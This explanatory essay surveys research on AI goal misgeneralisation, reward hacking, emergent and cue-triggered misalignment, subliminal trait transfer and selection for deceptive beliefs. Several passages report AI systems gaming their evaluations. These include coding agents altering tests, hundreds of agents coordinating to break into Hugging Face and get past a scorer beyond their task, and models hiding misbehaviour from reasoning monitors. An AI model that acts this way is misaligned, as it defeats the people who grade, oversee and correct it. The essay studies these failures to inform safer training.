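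The comparison with sugar fails in one respect. Someone who drinks too much cola is still pursuing what rewards her, because the sweetness itself is the reward. The CoinRun agents were rewarded for exactly what the researchers wanted, but they learned to pursue something else. One part of the program, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming, and another, the actor, chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic and the actor had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin.

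The researchers set up the confusion in CoinRun on purpose, so their result shows that goals can misgeneralise but not how often they do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) generalises the case of the two foragers: when training does not distinguish between two goals, an agent may learn the unintended one. This theorem does not show how often that happens either, or which goal an agent will learn. The goal may depend on peculiarities of the network. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although their training had not favoured colour over shape.

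### When agents learn the intended goal

A little variety in training can be enough to prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. The trained agents went for coins anywhere, including places where they had never seen one.

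Other tasks need more variety in training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always near the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

An agent may learn little from rare exceptions because standard training maximises average reward. Suppose running right wins the coin in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right gets 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so training does little to correct it. Natural selection also works on average results, so a forager whose proxy failed one time in a thousand would have left almost as many descendants as one whose proxy never failed.

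Developers can choose a different training target. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that minimises an agent's largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. Always running right then scores badly, however rare the levels where it fails, because it loses the whole reward in those levels. In theory, an ideal version of this method rules out goal misgeneralisation. Current versions reduced it compared with standard training but did not always prevent it, and the more advanced ones did better.

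An agent may even be able to work out the intended goal after conditions change. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that led an agent to pursue the coin in its new positions without any information about reward there. This agent kept learning in the new levels, whereas Langosco's agents had to act on what they already knew.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the broadest test so far. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, tries each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and tests whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will do there. Many of today's leading AI systems are trained in several stages, each with its own goals, and researchers know comparatively little about how the sequence shapes what an agent finally pursues. Reliable predictions would be more useful to developers than another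 example of failure, because developers could change the training before releasing the system.

### High scores without the work

In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task, as the coding agents that altered their tests did. This resembles a mouse drinking sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no calories. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents earned little reward once the coin had moved. Training on more varied levels helped those agents, but correcting reward hacking requires a better measure.

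Learning to hack rewards may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported this in a model that had learned to hack its rewards in the company's production training. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team substantially reduced this other misbehavior by telling the model during training that the hacks were allowed. This method, called inoculation prompting, doesn't stop the hacking, but it changes what else the model learns from it.

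The human mechanisms described earlier give no reason to expect such a spread; drinking diet cola, for example, doesn't make people dishonest. An experiment from earlier in 2025 suggests that language models may differ because what they learn from an output depends on the apparent reason for it. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to supply insecure computer code to users who had not asked for it, and the model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. A model trained on the same code, but in reply to users who wanted insecure examples for legitimate purposes such as teaching, showed no such general change. Betley's team suggested that those requests explained the code without malice. Similarly, a child who bluffs at cards may learn something different from a child who lies to her mother, even if both use the same words.

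Dubiński and colleagues have since found that this protection is incomplete. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the code with the innocent requests. It gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but when they worded the questions like its training requests, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

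This looks a little like a smoker who feels no craving until somebody takes out a lighter. In both cases, something learned in one setting stays hidden until a cue from that setting returns. The similarity is only in behaviour, and there is no evidence that the model has anything like a craving.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that described this behaviour. When they repeated the instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. The lower figure is probably the better guide to Anthropic's training, in which a model presumably learns from its own attempts. The team calls its experiments small and artificial but still thinks the method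 may be worth using. The danger for a developer is that a model passes the standard tests because none of them contains the cue.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave many agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the non-profit METR and one from Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 took part in the attack.

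Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they were looking for a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The order of events supports this judgement. Within hours of the first messages, the agents could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it, and they devoted much of their later work to getting past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

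The incident resembles reward hacking in that the agents pursued a passing score when they could not complete the real task. It also goes beyond the example of the mouse and the sweetener, because the agents made a long, organised study of how they would be graded, while a mouse drinks what tastes sweet without studying its own sense of taste. Drugs that act directly on the brain's reward system are perhaps the closest human parallel.

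Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail, because the results would help the others. A wish to pass its own test therefore does not explain everything each agent did. Some of these volunteers had little to lose, because they thought they had already spoiled their own chances. But Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes another agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and was then apparently persuaded into an experiment that would make it fail.

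It is not clear how training led to this. ExploitGym was being used as an evaluation, so the agents may have been acting on a tendency that earlier training rewarded, or on one that nobody rewarded directly. METR has called for independent investigations into such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

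The evidence about motives comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning. There was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their conclusion about the scorer is still fairly safe, because it rests on what hundreds of agents worked on over several days as well as their stated reasons.

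### Traits that pass from model to model

Models can pick up traits from other models, much as people pick up values from teachers and friends. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out replies containing anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, the network as it was before any special training.

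The young hunter who copied the best hunter's prayers along with his arrows also acquired something unrelated to the task. But he could see the prayers and could have left them out, whereas a person reading the numbers in the subliminal learning experiment would find no reference to cats. Human learners, unlike the models, also don't need to share a starting point with their teachers, since people take up values from others with different genes and upbringings. Subliminal learning therefore supports the general point that a learner can acquire more than its training was meant to teach, but it tells us little about why people copy those they admire.

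The effect is also fragile. Researchers often train a small addition to a network instead of changing all its weights, a method called LoRA. The new weights are

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where W₀ stands for the original weights, which stay fixed, B and A are small tables of numbers that training adjusts, α sets the size of the change and r, the rank, limits how complicated it can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that a love of cats passed best at a rank of 8 and a love of eagles at 64. A love of dolphins did not pass at any rank. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

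The effect also depended on the wording around the question. In one experiment, each training example began with a message telling the student that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. When the same message came before questions about animals, half of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without the message, 13 per cent did, compared with 9 per cent before training.

Nief and colleagues studied models with public weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models. The effect may be more robust in those models, but outsiders cannot check whether it also depends on LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

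The agents in the Hugging Face incident passed on their aims much more openly. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided these up and passed them along. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Their recruitment is closer to the spread of a human practice, since newcomers could read what the others were doing and why. But the investigators did not test what persuaded them. An agent may have joined because many others had, or because the plan looked likely to get its own task passed.

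### Choosing models by their test scores

Developers keep the models that do well on tests and build the next ones from them. If a harmful tendency doesn't lower the scores, nothing in this process removes it. Eicher (2026) explores the consequences in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it actually does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores become parents more often, and their offspring inherit their beliefs.

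Much depends on ρ, the correlation between looking good and doing good. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

When the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), 25 per cent of beliefs are deceptive before selection. When ρ is 0.8, the share is about 10 per cent. With ρ at 0, selection raised the average share to about 35 per cent, because the test removed beliefs that looked bad and kept harmful ones that looked good. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stricter selection changed the final result very little.

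Hanson worries that groups of people now fail too rarely for harmful norms to disappear. Eicher's models fail all the time, so the simulation is closer to the problem Edison Tan complains about, which is strong selection for a poor measure. It also suggests that Hanson's remedy would work only if stronger selection favored the groups with better norms.

Eicher then tried several ways to improve a more complicated version of the process. When the evaluators gradually became better at recognising real value, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with the basic version, but the models' test scores also fell. Changing the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value when used alone. The best results came from combining better evaluators, changing tests and mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs at random. This combination reduced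 the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 points without eliminating them, while real value rose and test scores held steady. Eicher did not try these changes in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

The simulation involved no actual AI system. Its beliefs are pairs of numbers that do not influence one another, and its models cannot try to fool their tests. Its results follow from its assumptions, and the main one, that developers choose models by imperfect tests, is realistic. Some evidence from real models also suggests that pressure to do well on a measure can hide a fault. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped mentioning it.

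### Will AI systems help people if they need them?

Lo and Zhao ask what would happen if AI systems competed to be copied over many generations. In their mathematical model, some copies of a system spend part of their resources helping people and so make fewer copies of themselves. Every AI system benefits from a healthier human population, including those that do nothing to help, so these benefits can't make helpfulness spread.

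Helping can spread if people reward it directly. Copies of the same system share weights and equipment, so a single fault may disable most of them at once. If people then repair the helpful copies first, helping works as insurance against such a fault.

Invented numbers show how. Suppose that in eight generations out of ten, a selfish copy leaves two successors and a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the other two there is a general breakdown, after which a selfish copy leaves 0.1 and a helpful one leaves 1. If a fraction f of the copies help, the long-run growth rate of the whole line is

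0.8 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

The line grows fastest when f is about 0.71, at 40 per cent a generation, compared with 38 per cent if every copy helps and 10 per cent if none does. But if people repaired all copies equally, helping would bring no advantage and selection would favour a line with no helpers.

Either AI systems or people can cause this arrangement to break down. AI systems might learn to repair themselves, or become so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. People might also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits whether or not they check. Relatives may have lost influence in a similar way once people needed less help from them.

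Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helpfulness, but less than people need to survive. In their model, AI systems that cannot repair themselves never drive the human population to zero, because they decline along with the people who maintain them. Penalties for unhelpful systems change nothing if they are too weak. If the penalties are very strong and evaluation is poor, systems do better by appearing helpful or evading control.

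This model describes what selection would favour, not what AI systems have done. At present they multiply only when people decide to copy them, and companies choose them for profit and reliability as well as for the good they do. The model's most useful lesson is that dependence alone is no protection, and that AI systems must also do better by helping people than by ignoring them.

### Culture without people

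In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions needed people to function. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a song needs people to sing it. If AI systems take over most of this work, these institutions could continue while doing less and less for people, even if no AI system rebels.

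The cultural part of the argument follows naturally from Boyd and Richerson's theory, in which even a value that lowers fertility needs people to learn it. The Shakers found too few converts. If AI systems wrote most stories, recommended them to one another and learned from them, an idea could become common without appealing to many people, and it could survive even if nobody who adopted it had children. This could remove the limit imposed by the need for living believers, although the Gebusi show that this limit was weak.

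So far the argument rests on reasoning about incentives. Nobody has measured a culture becoming worse for people because AI systems had taken over its transmission. People still choose much of what they read and watch, and AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, so human tastes still influence which ideas spread. The argument also concerns whether culture serves people's interests, which is different from whether it serves their fitness. A culture shaped by AI systems might encourage large families and still make people miserable. To test the argument, researchers could compare the ideas that spread among AI systems talking to one another with those that spread among people, and see which ones people would want to keep.
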